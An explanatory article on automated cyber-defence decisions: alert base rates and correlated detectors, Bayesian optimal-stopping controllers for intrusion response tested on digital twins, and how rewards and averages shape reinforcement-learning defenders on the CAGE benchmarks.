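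Studies of live networks usually report the number of alerts and attacks but not the number of harmless events examined, so readers can estimate the posterior but not the false-alarm rate. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, analysed 390 days of data, starting in June 2022, from two customers of a commercial security operations centre. The customers' networks produced about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents, or one incident for about every 700,000 alerts. That ratio makes the detectors look worse than they were, because it includes alerts from noisy rules that the centre normally suppresses, several alerts can belong to one incident, and the centre recorded an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded. Many of the other alerts correctly identified failed attacks, but a defender that isolates machines should still not act on those alerts.

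A few rules caused most of this noise. About 80 percent of the rules that triggered raised less than one alert a day, and some of these quiet rules helped detect incidents. An operator could let software act on alerts from a few quiet rules and send the rest to analysts. The alerts that software acted on would then have a much higher posterior probability of being real than the overall ratio suggests.

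*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from another operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent corresponded to real attacks. At that posterior probability, acting on every alert would make sense only if a missed attack did about 10,000 times as much harm as a false action. Another 49 percent of the alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, like the 02:40 login by an on-call engineer. Acting on those alerts would have been a mistake even though the rules had worked as intended.

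More recent data also show heavy alert loads. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts from six rules on a real company network in a week that included a simulated attack. In December 2025, an operations centre described in *SherAgent* (2026) received thousands of raw alerts a day, and hundreds still needed manual investigation after filtering. In a sample of 596 alerts, more than half were of a kind that had not occurred before, so past frequencies can't provide a posterior for them.

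For operational technology, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for attacks that flood a network with traffic. With the false-alarm rate limited to about 1 percent, it missed only 0.08 percent of attack samples in one benchmark. But at 340 decisions a second, it would produce about 7,400 false alerts an hour, and only 14 percent of its alerts would be genuine if one traffic record in 1,000 belonged to an attack. Alemayehu and colleagues call the 1 percent limit "too loose for unattended use". A limit of 0.1 percent cuts the false alerts to 313 an hour and raises the genuine share to 79 percent. At Axelsson's much lower base rate, only about 7 percent of alerts would be genuine even with this stricter limit. The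 researchers note that an automated response based on these alerts would need its own hazard assessment.

Rates measured on a benchmark or simulator may not hold in a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, applied the same kinds of simulated attack to recorded data from a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. With false alarms limited to 0.1 percent, classical statistical detectors caught every instance of six out of seven attack types on the simulator, at the second of four severity levels. Detection rates fell on the real facility's data, by amounts that varied with the detector and the attack. Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other, so a simulator can help an operator choose a detector but cannot supply the rates for Bayes' rule. Language models have a similar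 problem. In *HIDBench* (2026), the average share of their alerts that were genuine was 84 percent on an older set of attack data and 24 percent on a newer one.

Operators can sometimes improve the posterior by raising the base rate instead of improving the detector. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a detector of malicious packages at PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Its false-alarm rate was one in 1,000, which gives a 2 percent posterior in Axelsson's example. But 53 percent of its alarms were genuine (2.48 genuine and 2.18 false a day), because malicious packages are far more common among new uploads than intrusions are among log records. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends checking only high-value decision points.

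The water plant could apply this by having its defender examine only program downloads. Suppose engineers make 50 legitimate downloads a year and an attacker makes one every two years. If a detector catches 90 percent of malicious downloads and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones, the posterior probability that a flagged download is malicious is about 47 percent. Its false-alarm rate is 10,000 times worse than that of the defender that examines every connection, but its alarms are far more likely to be correct. However, it would miss any attack that does not involve a download.

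### Does combining alarms solve the problem?

The main reply to Axelsson is that a defender does not have to rely on a single alarm. Suppose two detectors each catch 70 percent of intrusions and have a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. An alarm from either is 700 times as likely during an intrusion as during normal activity. The odds of an intrusion start at 1 to 49,999. One alarm raises them to 700 to 49,999, a probability of about 1.4 percent. If the detectors' errors are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 700 again, to 490,000 to 49,999, a probability of about 91 percent. Alarms from both detectors would therefore be stronger evidence than one alarm from a detector with a false-alarm rate of only one in 100,000.

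Requiring both detectors to agree misses more attacks, because only 49 percent of intrusions trigger both. Adding a third detector and acting when any two agree raises the detection rate to 78 percent, with a posterior of 84 percent. The loss can be much greater if one detector is weak. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) tested a rule-based detector and a learned one on the same recorded traffic. The rule-based detector caught 61 of 105 attacks and produced 97 false positives. The learned one raised a single alert, which was genuine. Acting only when the two agreed would have removed every false positive but stopped at most one attack.

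The more serious weakness is the assumption that the detectors' errors are independent. Under that assumption, when the first detector gives a false alarm, the second has only a one in 1,000 chance of giving one too. The next table shows the effect of raising that chance while everything else stays the same.

| Chance that the second detector also gives a false alarm when the first does | Posterior after both alarms |
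|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

A 1 percent chance of repeating the mistake is enough to halve the posterior, even though it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.009. At 50 percent, the second alarm adds almost nothing.

Detectors often raise the same false alarms because an unusual but harmless event affects them all. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) compared many detectors on data from a French nuclear power station and found that certain false positives recurred across them. Two coincided with scheduled shutdowns of a reactor, and another with high river flow followed by a strong spring tide. Additional detectors of the same kind would probably have raised the same false alarms on those days.

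The same problem affects the 02:40 login. An unusual connection raised the probability of an attack to 29 percent, and a night-time program download then raised it to 80 percent, on the assumption that the two clues were unrelated. But an engineer called in to fix a pump would probably cause both. If half of the harmless unusual connections are followed by a download, then a download is at most twice as likely during an attack, even if every attack includes one. The second clue therefore raises the probability of an attack from 29 percent to no more than 45 percent.

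On a busy network, an operator can check directly whether detectors make the same mistakes. Independent detectors on Axelsson's network would give a false alarm on the same event about once every ten days. If shared false alarms happened once a day instead, the posterior probability of an intrusion when both detectors raise an alarm would be about 49 percent, because both also catch about one intrusion a day. A few weeks of records would be enough to distinguish these rates. The water plant would need much longer, since it has only about 88 false alarms a year and a 1 percent overlap would produce less than one shared false alarm in that time.

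The best recent evidence for combining alerts comes from Uetz and colleagues, who tested five ways of scoring them, such as counting how many different rules had triggered on the same machine. They used eight datasets, one from a company network and the others from test environments. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen genuine alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Combining all five scores gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single score and 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Ranking alerts this well would save analysts a lot of work, but it is not nearly accurate enough for automated action. At an AUROC of 0.92, about 1,200 of 15,000 false alerts in a week would, on average, rank above a genuine one.

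Another way to combine alarms is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* found in simulations that a simple rule for how long to wait did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. A Bayesian controller goes further by updating its belief after each observation.

### Attackers who provoke a response

The calculations above assume that false alarms are accidental, but an attacker who can cause an alarm on a healthy machine can also trigger the response to it. If the water plant's defender cuts off the workstation whenever it detects certain activity, an attacker who can imitate that activity can lock the engineers out without controlling the workstation. The attacker can also do this when losing the workstation would cause the most harm.

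An alarm is normally good evidence of compromise because it is much more likely on a compromised machine than on a healthy one, 700 times more likely in the example above. Once an attacker can trigger it at will on healthy machines, that ratio approaches one. The alarm may still be evidence of an attack somewhere, but it no longer helps the defender identify which machine is compromised. Suppose a detector on Axelsson's network catches 70 percent of intrusions and gives one false alarm a day, so that 58 percent of its alarms are genuine. If an attacker triggers 20 more alarms on healthy machines in one day, only 6 percent of that day's alarms will point to a compromised machine.

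Tests on ordinary traffic cannot predict how many alarms an attacker will provoke. The number depends on what the attacker knows and wants, and it may rise from zero to dozens a day once someone discovers that the method works. The measured false-alarm rate may remain accurate for accidental alarms even when attackers provoke most of the false actions. Requiring two alarms helps only if the attacker cannot provoke both. Blakely's experiment does not settle how well detectors resist such an attacker, because its simulated attacks stayed within each plant's limits but were not designed to exploit a particular detector.

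False alarms can also help an attacker more gradually. Axelsson mentions old advice from physical security that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and likely to ignore one more. In software, when a detection rule raises too many false alarms, engineers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule will not trigger. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them only 304 times, and an estimated 87 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. An attacker without special privileges could meet 64 percent of the exclusions based on file locations. So every wave of false alarms, accidental or provoked, may leave a lasting gap in detection that raises the rate of missed attacks.

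For provoked responses, an operator can calculate a limit on the damage without a false-alarm rate. The calculation assumes that an attacker can trigger every action the defender is allowed to take, at the worst possible time. For a company whose defender can disconnect 1,000 laptops for ten minutes each, the limit is about $50,000 per wave of disconnections. For the water plant's single workstation, it is $5 million. If the operator cannot accept that loss, a more accurate detector will not remove the risk, and the defender should have weaker powers.

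## A Bayesian controller that decides when to intervene

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, developed Bayesian controllers that act once the estimated probability of an attack is high enough, and tested them against real exploits on emulated networks. They prove that the best policy has a simple form within a mathematical model of the network. But the model may not fit a real network, and a small mistake in it can make a controller very confident and wrong.

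### The decision problem

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats the timing of a response as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of repeated decisions about something the decision-maker cannot see directly.

The hidden state is whether an intrusion is under way. Every 30 seconds the controller observes three counts (severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts) and chooses either to continue, which changes nothing, or to stop, which means taking the next defensive action on a fixed list. The last action on the list blocks all outside access to the network.

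The model also needs the probability that an intrusion begins in a given step, which Hammar and Stadler set at 1 percent, and a score for each outcome. In the version with a single defensive action, the controller gains 1 point for each step of normal service, loses 9 for each step of an intrusion, and gains 12.5 for stopping an intrusion. If it acts when there is no intrusion, it gains nothing and the episode ends, so it loses all the service points it would have gained afterwards.

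### Updating the belief

After each step, the controller revises its belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. It first allows for the chance p that an intrusion has just begun:

c = b + (1 − b)p.

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation o:

b′ = c f(o|1) / [c f(o|1) + (1 − c) f(o|0)].

Here f(o|1) is the probability of the observation during an intrusion, and f(o|0) is its probability in normal operation. Suppose the belief starts at zero, p is 1 percent, and the alert count is 20 times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation. The belief then rises to about 17 percent, and a second such count raises it to 81 percent.

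The belief depends heavily on p. At 1 percent per step, the model's average time to an intrusion is 50 minutes, which is convenient in an experiment. Even if the observations were equally likely with and without an intrusion, the belief would pass 75 percent after 69 minutes because of p alone. The water plant faces one serious attack every two years, or about 2.1 million steps, so its p should be about 21,000 times smaller. A single observation would then have to be about 21,000 times stronger as evidence to produce the same belief.

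### Why the best policy can be a threshold

Deciding when to take a disruptive action while evidence is still arriving is called an optimal stopping problem. With only one action, the best policy is to act whenever the belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a fixed threshold. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* proves this, as does its earlier version, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021).

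The proof compares the value of acting now with the value of waiting. Acting now is worth 12.5b points on average, which is a straight line in the belief b. The value of waiting is a curve that bends upwards, because a controller that knows which of two beliefs is correct can do at least as well, on average, as one that has only their average. A straight line can lie above such a curve over only one unbroken range of beliefs. When an intrusion is certain, waiting loses 9 points a step, so that range must extend up to 100 percent, and its lower end is the threshold.

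Hammar and Stadler's scores limit where the threshold can lie. If the controller waits one step and then acts regardless, it gains about 1.1 points when there is no intrusion and loses 9 when there is one. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once when the believed probability of intrusion is below 1.1/(1.1 + 9), or about 11 percent. If the controller would instead always know the truth after one more step, waiting would be worth 112.5 points when there is no intrusion, mostly from future service. Acting at once would then be better only above 112.5/(112.5 + 9), or 93 percent. The real threshold lies between 11 and 93 percent, depending on how informative the alerts are. These fractions have the same form as the loss-based threshold for a single alarm, with the loss from waiting one more step replacing the loss from a missed attack.

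When the controller has several actions, each has its own threshold. Mild actions come first and need less certainty, and blocking all outside access needs the most. This result also assumes that higher alert counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion than lower ones. An attacker who switches off logging could break this assumption, because unusually few alerts would then be a sign of an intrusion.

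### Measuring alerts on a digital twin

The belief update needs both f(o|1) and f(o|0), but an operator cannot attack a working network to measure f(o|1). Hammar and Stadler therefore built a running copy of the network, which they call an emulation system in early papers and a digital twin in later ones. It reproduced 31 components, including web servers, databases and the gateway, as software containers on one large server. Other containers simulated ordinary users, and the links between containers had realistic speeds and packet losses.

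They then ran scripted attacks and recorded the three counts over 21,000 steps, or about 175 hours of operation. They used the frequencies of those counts during an intrusion as the model's f(o|1), and the frequencies without one as f(o|0).

Hammar and Stadler next trained the controller in a much faster simulator that drew its alert counts from these frequencies. Their algorithm changes the thresholds slightly in one direction and then in the other, simulates an episode with each version, and moves the thresholds towards the version that did better. Because it learns only one number for each action, it converged faster than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, although both came close to the best possible policy within an hour. Finally, they returned the trained policies to the twin and ran them on live logs.

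More measurements make the frequencies more accurate for the twin, but not necessarily for the real network. The frequencies of rare values are also hard to estimate. A later experiment in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) used about 100,000 measurements of an alert score with 26,178 possible values, fewer than four per value on average. If a value appears in the attack data but never in the normal data, raw frequencies give it a probability of zero during normal operation, and the controller's belief that an attack is under way jumps to 100 percent the first time it occurs. Fitting a smooth curve to the frequencies avoids the zeros, but the belief then depends on the curve's shape where there is almost no data.

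### Results against three scripted attackers

Hammar and Stadler tested three attackers. The novice scanned the network noisily and guessed passwords, and revoking user certificates was enough to stop it. The experienced attacker scanned more quietly and mixed password guessing with exploits, and stopping it also required blocking suspicious addresses. The expert used only exploits that need no guessing, and the controller had to block the gateway to stop it. The last two attackers produced alert counts that mostly overlapped with those of normal operation.

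The researchers compared the learned policies with three others. The first acted on any alert. The second relied on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, and counted every 100 packets that Snort dropped as one defensive action. The third was an ideal policy that was given the exact start time of the intrusion, which no real defender would have.

The learned policies prevented nearly all intrusions, rarely acted before one had begun, and came close to the ideal policy's score. They did clearly better than Snort and the any-alert rule. They did best against the novice attacker and were more likely to act too early against the other two. They performed slightly worse on the twin than in the simulator.

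These results show that the method works on the network and attacks that supplied its data, but they provide weak evidence about failure rates. Each evaluation used 500 simulated episodes and five on the twin. Even if all five succeeded, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure probability would be 45 percent. Hammar and Stadler repeated the evaluation throughout five training runs, which adds evidence, but each policy faced the same attacker it had trained against. Their confidence intervals describe variation between training runs and do not estimate how often a finished controller would fail.

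The false-action rate is also hard to judge from short episodes. Each contains about 50 minutes of normal operation, so acting too early in 1 percent of them would mean about 105 false actions a year. Even 500 episodes without a false action would cover only 17 days, and the 95 percent upper bound would be about 63 false actions a year. That bound would hold only if the simulated alerts matched the real ones.

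### An attacker who chooses the moment

The scripted attackers started at random times and never reacted to the defender. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) replaced them with an attacker that chooses when to start and when to give up. This attacker is deliberately powerful. It sees everything the defender sees, including the belief, and knows the defender's past actions.

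The problem is now a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hammar and Stadler approximated its equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. They had the two sides play repeatedly, each learning a best reply to the mixture of strategies the other had used so far. The defender again has thresholds, but near a threshold it acts with some probability, so the attacker can't predict it exactly. At an exact equilibrium, the attacker can't push the defender's average score below a known value, whatever timing it chooses.

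The defender had seven actions this time, and the alert data came from 23,000 steps on the twin. As the attacker adapted, the Snort and any-alert policies did worse while the learned defender improved. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned defender and three against Snort, a difference of about 30 seconds. The any-alert rule kept intrusions even shorter, because it usually took all its actions before an attack began. Snort blocked slightly less legitimate traffic than the learned defender but let more of the attack through.

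The attacker did best when the defender's belief was around 25 percent. At that level the defender is uncertain enough to make mistakes, but its belief is still too low for it to use all its actions. This suggests that a patient attacker would look for moments when the network is already a little noisy.

This attacker adapts only its timing. Once an intrusion starts, it draws its commands at random from a fixed list, so it cannot learn to prefer the ones that raise few alerts. The defender also assumes a particular attacker strategy when updating its belief, so the belief is a correct probability only if the real attacker follows that strategy.

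Hammar and Stadler did not test the learned strategies on the network that the twin copied, "due to safety reasons". They argue that similar scores in the simulator and on the twin give confidence that the strategies would also work on that network. But the simulator's alerts came from the twin, so the similar scores mainly show that the simulator is a good copy of the twin, and the gap between simulated and real networks remains.

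### When the model is wrong

Maintenance can make a controller's model wrong. Suppose the model for the water plant puts the chance of an alert in each step at 60 percent during an attack and 10 percent in normal operation. Ignoring the chance of a new intrusion, the controller then multiplies the odds of an attack by six after each alert. But engineers have begun replacing network equipment, and alerts now occur in 30 percent of normal steps, so the controller should multiply the odds by only two.

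| Alerts in a row | Controller's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 89% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 98% | 6.0% |

After six alerts in three minutes, the controller cuts off the workstation with a stated confidence of 98 percent that there is an attack, although the correct probability is only 6 percent. Even with a threshold as low as 1 percent, the controller acts too early, because it responds to the second alert, when the correct probability is still only 0.4 percent.

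Such runs of alerts are also much more common than the model implies. On a healthy machine with a 10 percent alert rate, six alerts in a row should occur about once every 386 days. At 30 percent, they occur about every 16 hours, so a threefold error in the alert rate makes this false action more than 500 times as frequent.

Collecting more evidence does not necessarily help. A step without an alert lowers the odds of an attack, because the controller's model assumes that 90 percent of normal steps and 40 percent of attack steps produce no alert. At a 30 percent alert rate, the increases and decreases in the odds almost cancel out. Above about 31 percent, the odds grow on average, and the controller calculates an increasingly high probability of an attack that does not exist.

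None of this contradicts the optimality proofs, which show that no policy does better on average than the best threshold policy if intrusions begin with probability p, alerts follow f(o|1) and f(o|0), and the scores reflect what the operator wants. In the maintenance example, f(o|0) is wrong, so the theorem does not apply. Hammar presents the overall programme as solving the previously unsolved problem of demonstrating optimal responses to intrusions on an IT infrastructure. "Optimal" there has to mean the best within a model estimated from a digital twin. Hammar and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a static network and an accurate model, partly because defenders misjudge attackers. Their example is NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Many organisations first treated it as ordinary ransomware, which delayed an effective response.

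### Learning when every available model is wrong

Hammar and colleagues let the controller keep learning which model to use. It starts with a set of candidate models and a probability for each, which they call its conjecture. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, samples one model according to them, and uses that model to update its belief about the intrusion. It then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action as if the sampled model were true. The candidates don't have to include the correct model.

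They prove that the controller's probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates that best fit the observations. For each candidate m, the misfit is

K(m) = average of ln[P(observation | truth) / P(observation | m)],

where the average covers the situations that the controller actually meets. A value of zero means that the candidate predicts the observations perfectly.

Suppose the water plant's candidates for the normal alert rate are 10 and 25 percent, and the true rate is 30 percent. Their misfits are 0.154 and 0.006, so the odds will shift towards 25 percent. Starting from even odds, the controller would need about 31 steps on average, or 16 minutes, to reach odds of 99 to 1 for that candidate. Six alerts in a row would then produce a belief of 16 percent, which is well above the correct 6 percent but much closer to it than the 98 percent produced by the 10 percent model. During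 those 16 minutes, though, the 10 percent model could have triggered the response.

The example also assumes that the machine is known to be healthy while the controller learns. Otherwise, a higher alert rate could mean either maintenance or an attack. An attacker who slowly raises the number of alerts might teach the controller to treat them as normal.

The convergence proof has several conditions, most importantly that the true parameters stay fixed. Every possible observation must also have a positive probability under at least one candidate, and the controller must initially give every candidate a nonzero probability. The controller's behaviour may not settle even if its conjecture converges. If both sides' behaviour does settle, it reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player does its best according to the models that fit its own experience, though those models may still be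 wrong. The outcome matches an ordinary equilibrium only under stronger conditions, including that the best-fitting model predicts observations exactly as the true one does.

Another theorem limits how far the look-ahead strategy can fall short of the best one, but the limit is often loose. The theorem assumes that the conjecture predicts the game correctly over the look-ahead period. If the controller discounts the future by 10 percent a step, it must look 29 steps ahead before the theorem guarantees a smaller error than the starting strategy's. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

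Hammar and colleagues tested the method in four simulated scenarios and one on a digital twin with 64 servers. In one simulation, the controller correctly identified whether there were 9 or 12 users after 18 steps. It never converged when the number changed at every step. The defender performed worse as the error in its conjecture grew. Adding candidate conjectures makes it more likely that one of them fits, but slows learning. Convergence took about 13 minutes with two candidates and 30 minutes with 192.

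The test on the twin involved a change like the maintenance example. At first, 5 percent of legitimate traffic and 30 percent of attack traffic caused a high-priority alert. After 50 steps, these figures rose to 30 and 80 percent. The attacker was initially three times as likely as a legitimate user to cause a medium-priority alert, but after the change a legitimate user was three times as likely as the attacker to cause one. The learning controller adapted, and was among the best at both sparing legitimate traffic and blocking the attacker. A version of Snort that blocked traffic only on high-priority alerts was also among the best at the first, and a version that blocked on medium-priority alerts was among the best at the second.

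This is encouraging, but the controller had only two candidate models, one correct before the change and one correct after it. The test therefore shows that the controller can switch between known conditions. Only the simulations tested a controller that had no correct candidate. The attacker in the twin test also attacked at every step, which gave the controller far more data about attacks than a real plant would provide.

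### Checking whether the belief deserves confidence

An operator can test the controller's beliefs separately from the policy that uses them. The beliefs are calibrated if, for example, an attack is really under way about 98 percent of the times the controller reports 98 percent. A few responses can be enough to reveal gross overconfidence. If investigators find that three of the first ten responses at 98 percent were false, a calibrated controller would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of doing so badly. Confirming good calibration takes much longer because real attacks are rare. Investigators also have to examine the machines on which the controller did not act to find the attacks it missed.

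Checking the model's predictions against the actual alerts is faster. An hour contains 120 steps, so the plant's model predicts about 12 alerts in normal operation and 72 during an attack. Maintenance produces about 36. That count is very unlikely under either explanation, but Bayes' rule only compares the two, so it cannot show that both fit poorly. A separate check could detect the mismatch and suspend the automated response or ask a person to decide. But it would need at least several minutes of data, and the false response can trigger in three minutes. An attack unlike those in the model could also produce 36 alerts, so suspending the response could leave a real attack unanswered.

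The plant could instead add maintenance to the model as a third hidden state. If maintenance is under way 5 percent of the time, six alerts in a row give a 56 percent probability of an attack and a 43 percent probability of maintenance. If the controller also reads in the work schedule that maintenance is in progress, the probability of an attack falls to 6 percent. A reliable link to the schedule would help more here than a better algorithm, but only with changes that someone has recorded.

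### Making a wrong action cheaper

Another approach is to design the system so that a mistaken belief does little damage. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) runs copies of a service on separate machines, which vote on every reply. Each machine has its own controller, which estimates the probability that the machine is compromised and restores it from a clean copy when that probability passes a threshold. A central controller adds machines when too few are healthy. The system needs at least 2f + 1 + k machines to tolerate f failed or compromised machines while k others are being restored. With four machines, it can tolerate one failed or compromised machine while another is being restored.

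A false action now interrupts one copy while the others keep working. Hammar and Stadler also set a maximum time between restorations, so each machine eventually returns to a clean state even if its controller never detects an attack. This limits the duration of a missed attack without relying on the alert model.

Availability was the share of time in which no more than f machines were compromised or crashed, and recovery time was the delay between a compromise and the start of restoration. In tests with ten types of intrusion, availability was close to 100 percent, and restoration began about ten times sooner than in systems that restore machines on a fixed schedule.

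The model assumes that machines fail independently, which Hammar and Stadler justify by spreading the machines geographically and running different software on each. Suppose each of four machines is compromised 1 percent of the time. Two or more would be compromised at once for about 5 hours a year if the compromises were independent, but for about 88 hours if one weakness always let an attacker into all four together. The design also assumes that an attacker who takes over a service cannot reach the controller on the same machine.

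At the water plant, this approach could protect a server that collects readings or passes on commands. Hammar and Stadler mention industrial control systems as one use. The approach is harder to apply to the engineering workstation, where an engineer may be halfway through a program download.

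## Defenders trained by reinforcement learning: what the CAGE challenges measure

To train a defender by reinforcement learning, a designer needs a network for the software to practise on, an attacker and a score, but does not have to estimate how likely each alert is during an attack, as the designer of a Bayesian controller must. Many researchers take all three from the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of public competitions organised by defence scientists from five allied countries. The challenges run on CybORG, a program that simulates a network under attack. Researchers can use it to test a defender against thousands of attacks, but the results depend on how the score weights different kinds of harm and on how closely the simulation resembles a real network.

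### The CAGE 2 network and its score

CAGE 2, the most widely used version, simulates a company network of 13 machines in three sections separated by firewalls. The first section has five user computers, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has an operational server and three other machines. An attacker who starts on a user computer has to take over an enterprise server before reaching the operational server. Disrupting the operational server counts as an "impact". One scripted attacker, B-line, knows part of the layout and takes the shortest path to that server, while another, Meander, explores at random.

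At each step, the defender receives 52 bits, four for each machine, and chooses one of 145 actions. It can wait, monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malicious software, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy.

The score starts at zero and can only fall. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every compromised user computer after the first and 1 point for every compromised enterprise server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine, because restoring interrupts service, and 10 points for each impact. A score of −10 over 100 steps could therefore come from one impact, ten restorations, or one extra user computer that stayed compromised throughout. At the water plant, an impact could make the water unsafe, while one extra compromised user computer might do no harm.

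CAGE 4 replaces the single defender with several that must work together. This makes learning harder because each defender faces a network that changes as the others learn, and the number of joint choices grows quickly. Two defenders with 145 actions each would have 21,025 combinations of actions.

### How a policy learns from the score

The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the 52 bits and gives a probability for each of the 145 actions. Before training, its choices are close to random. The training program runs the simulator for a while, picks actions according to these probabilities, and records what the defender observed, what it did and how many points it lost. For each action it then adds up the rewards that followed, giving later ones less weight:

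G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward right after the action, r₂ is the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is often 0.99. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict G from the observation. The program makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to a higher total than the critic predicted, and less likely if the total was lower. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, so that a few lucky episodes do not change it too much. The cycle then repeats, often for millions of steps.

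The points determine how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose that leaving a machine alone leads, with probability q, to one impact 20 steps later. The expected discounted loss is q × 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2q. Restoring the machine loses 1 point whether or not an attacker is there, so training should favour restoring it when q is above about 12 percent. The water plant's thresholds, calculated earlier from its losses, were 0.04 percent and about 1 percent. A policy trained on CAGE's points would therefore wait too long there, and an engineer could not correct this by changing one number in the finished policy, as they could with a Bayesian controller's threshold.

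### What a simulator can supply

A strong argument for simulation is that it can test defenders against far more attacks than a real plant would face. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained 25 policies for each scoring method and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes, which gives 25,000 attacks per method. The water plant, with one serious attack every two years, would take 50,000 years to face as many.

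The simulator also records which machines the attacker holds at every moment. On a live network, nobody can count missed attacks reliably because some stay undiscovered. And a policy that is still learning makes mistakes constantly, which no operator could allow on working equipment.

Failures in a simulator are often more informative than successes. If a defender regularly loses to a simple scripted attacker on a network of 13 machines, an operator has good reason to reject it without further tests. Winning is necessary, but it may depend on details of the simulator that a real network does not share.

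### What an average score hides

Researchers usually report a defender's average score per episode. Bates and colleagues note that the CAGE 4 benchmark and a hierarchical learning method designed for it were also evaluated this way, which leaves the worst outcomes unexamined.

If a defender completes 100 episodes without an impact, the formula for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the share of episodes with an impact, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 such episodes, the bound is 0.3 percent. If every episode is one attack, that bound falls within the SIL 2 range but not SIL 3. It does not cover attackers outside the test.

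Averages can also favour the more dangerous of two defenders. Suppose one defender loses a single machine in 990 out of 1,000 episodes and all 13 machines in the other ten, for an average loss of 1.12 machines. A second defender loses two machines in every episode, so its average is worse, but it never loses the whole network.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) shows this difference by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. For the first defender, these are the ten disasters and 40 ordinary episodes, which average 3.4 machines lost. For the second, the average is still 2. But CVaR at 5 percent is also too coarse for a critical system. If the first defender lost the whole network only once in 10,000 episodes, its CVaR would be 1.02, almost the same as if it never did. A plant would need CVaR at a much smaller percentage, which takes far more episodes to estimate.

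Training adds another source of variation, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies. In one of Bates and colleagues' experiments, on a simulated network of 50 machines, 23 of 25 runs produced a policy that never lost a machine. The average across all 25 was 1.36 compromised machines, so the other two policies must have averaged about 17. The interquartile range, a common measure of spread, would be zero here and would not reflect the two bad policies.

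An operator can choose the best of the 25 policies to install, but should then test it again on new episodes. Suppose all 25 policies actually fail in 0.3 percent of episodes. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 episodes without a failure, so there is a 72 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. A confidence bound calculated from that policy's failure-free test would be misleading.

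### How the choice of reward changes the defender

Bates and colleagues tested whether detailed scores such as CAGE's produce good defenders by comparing them with sparse rewards, which give or subtract points only in a few situations. One sparse reward gave the defender a point for each step in which the network was clean, and nothing otherwise. A second also subtracted a point when every machine was compromised, and a third used only that penalty. The detailed rewards subtracted a point for each compromised machine, and some also penalised defensive actions.

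Scores from different reward functions cannot be compared directly, so the researchers instead counted compromised machines, taking the highest number at any moment within a step. If an attacker holds two machines, takes a third, and loses it before the step ends, this measure records three compromised machines, whereas ordinary evaluation would record two.

Most of the experiments used Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which the machines form a chain and every attack succeeds. The table shows PPO's average results across networks of 2 to 50 machines and different orders of play, with a decoy among the available actions.

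| Reward | Average number of compromised machines |
|---|---|
| Point for a clean network, penalty for a fully compromised one | 2.00 |
| Point for a clean network | 2.69 |
| Penalty per compromised machine, plus action penalties | 6.21 |
| Penalty per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Penalty only for a fully compromised network | 10.29 |

Rewarding a clean network worked well partly because each episode began with one, so the defender received the reward early and often. Penalising only total defeat worked badly because the defender received a learning signal less often as it improved. The researchers also shifted the clean-network reward so that it was never positive, which hardly changed the results when the order of play was fixed. The reward's advantage therefore seems to come from its simplicity rather than from being positive.

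The results for CAGE 2 are less clear. These experiments used the B-line attacker and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with bugs removed. Their clean-network reward also required the attacker to remain among the user computers.

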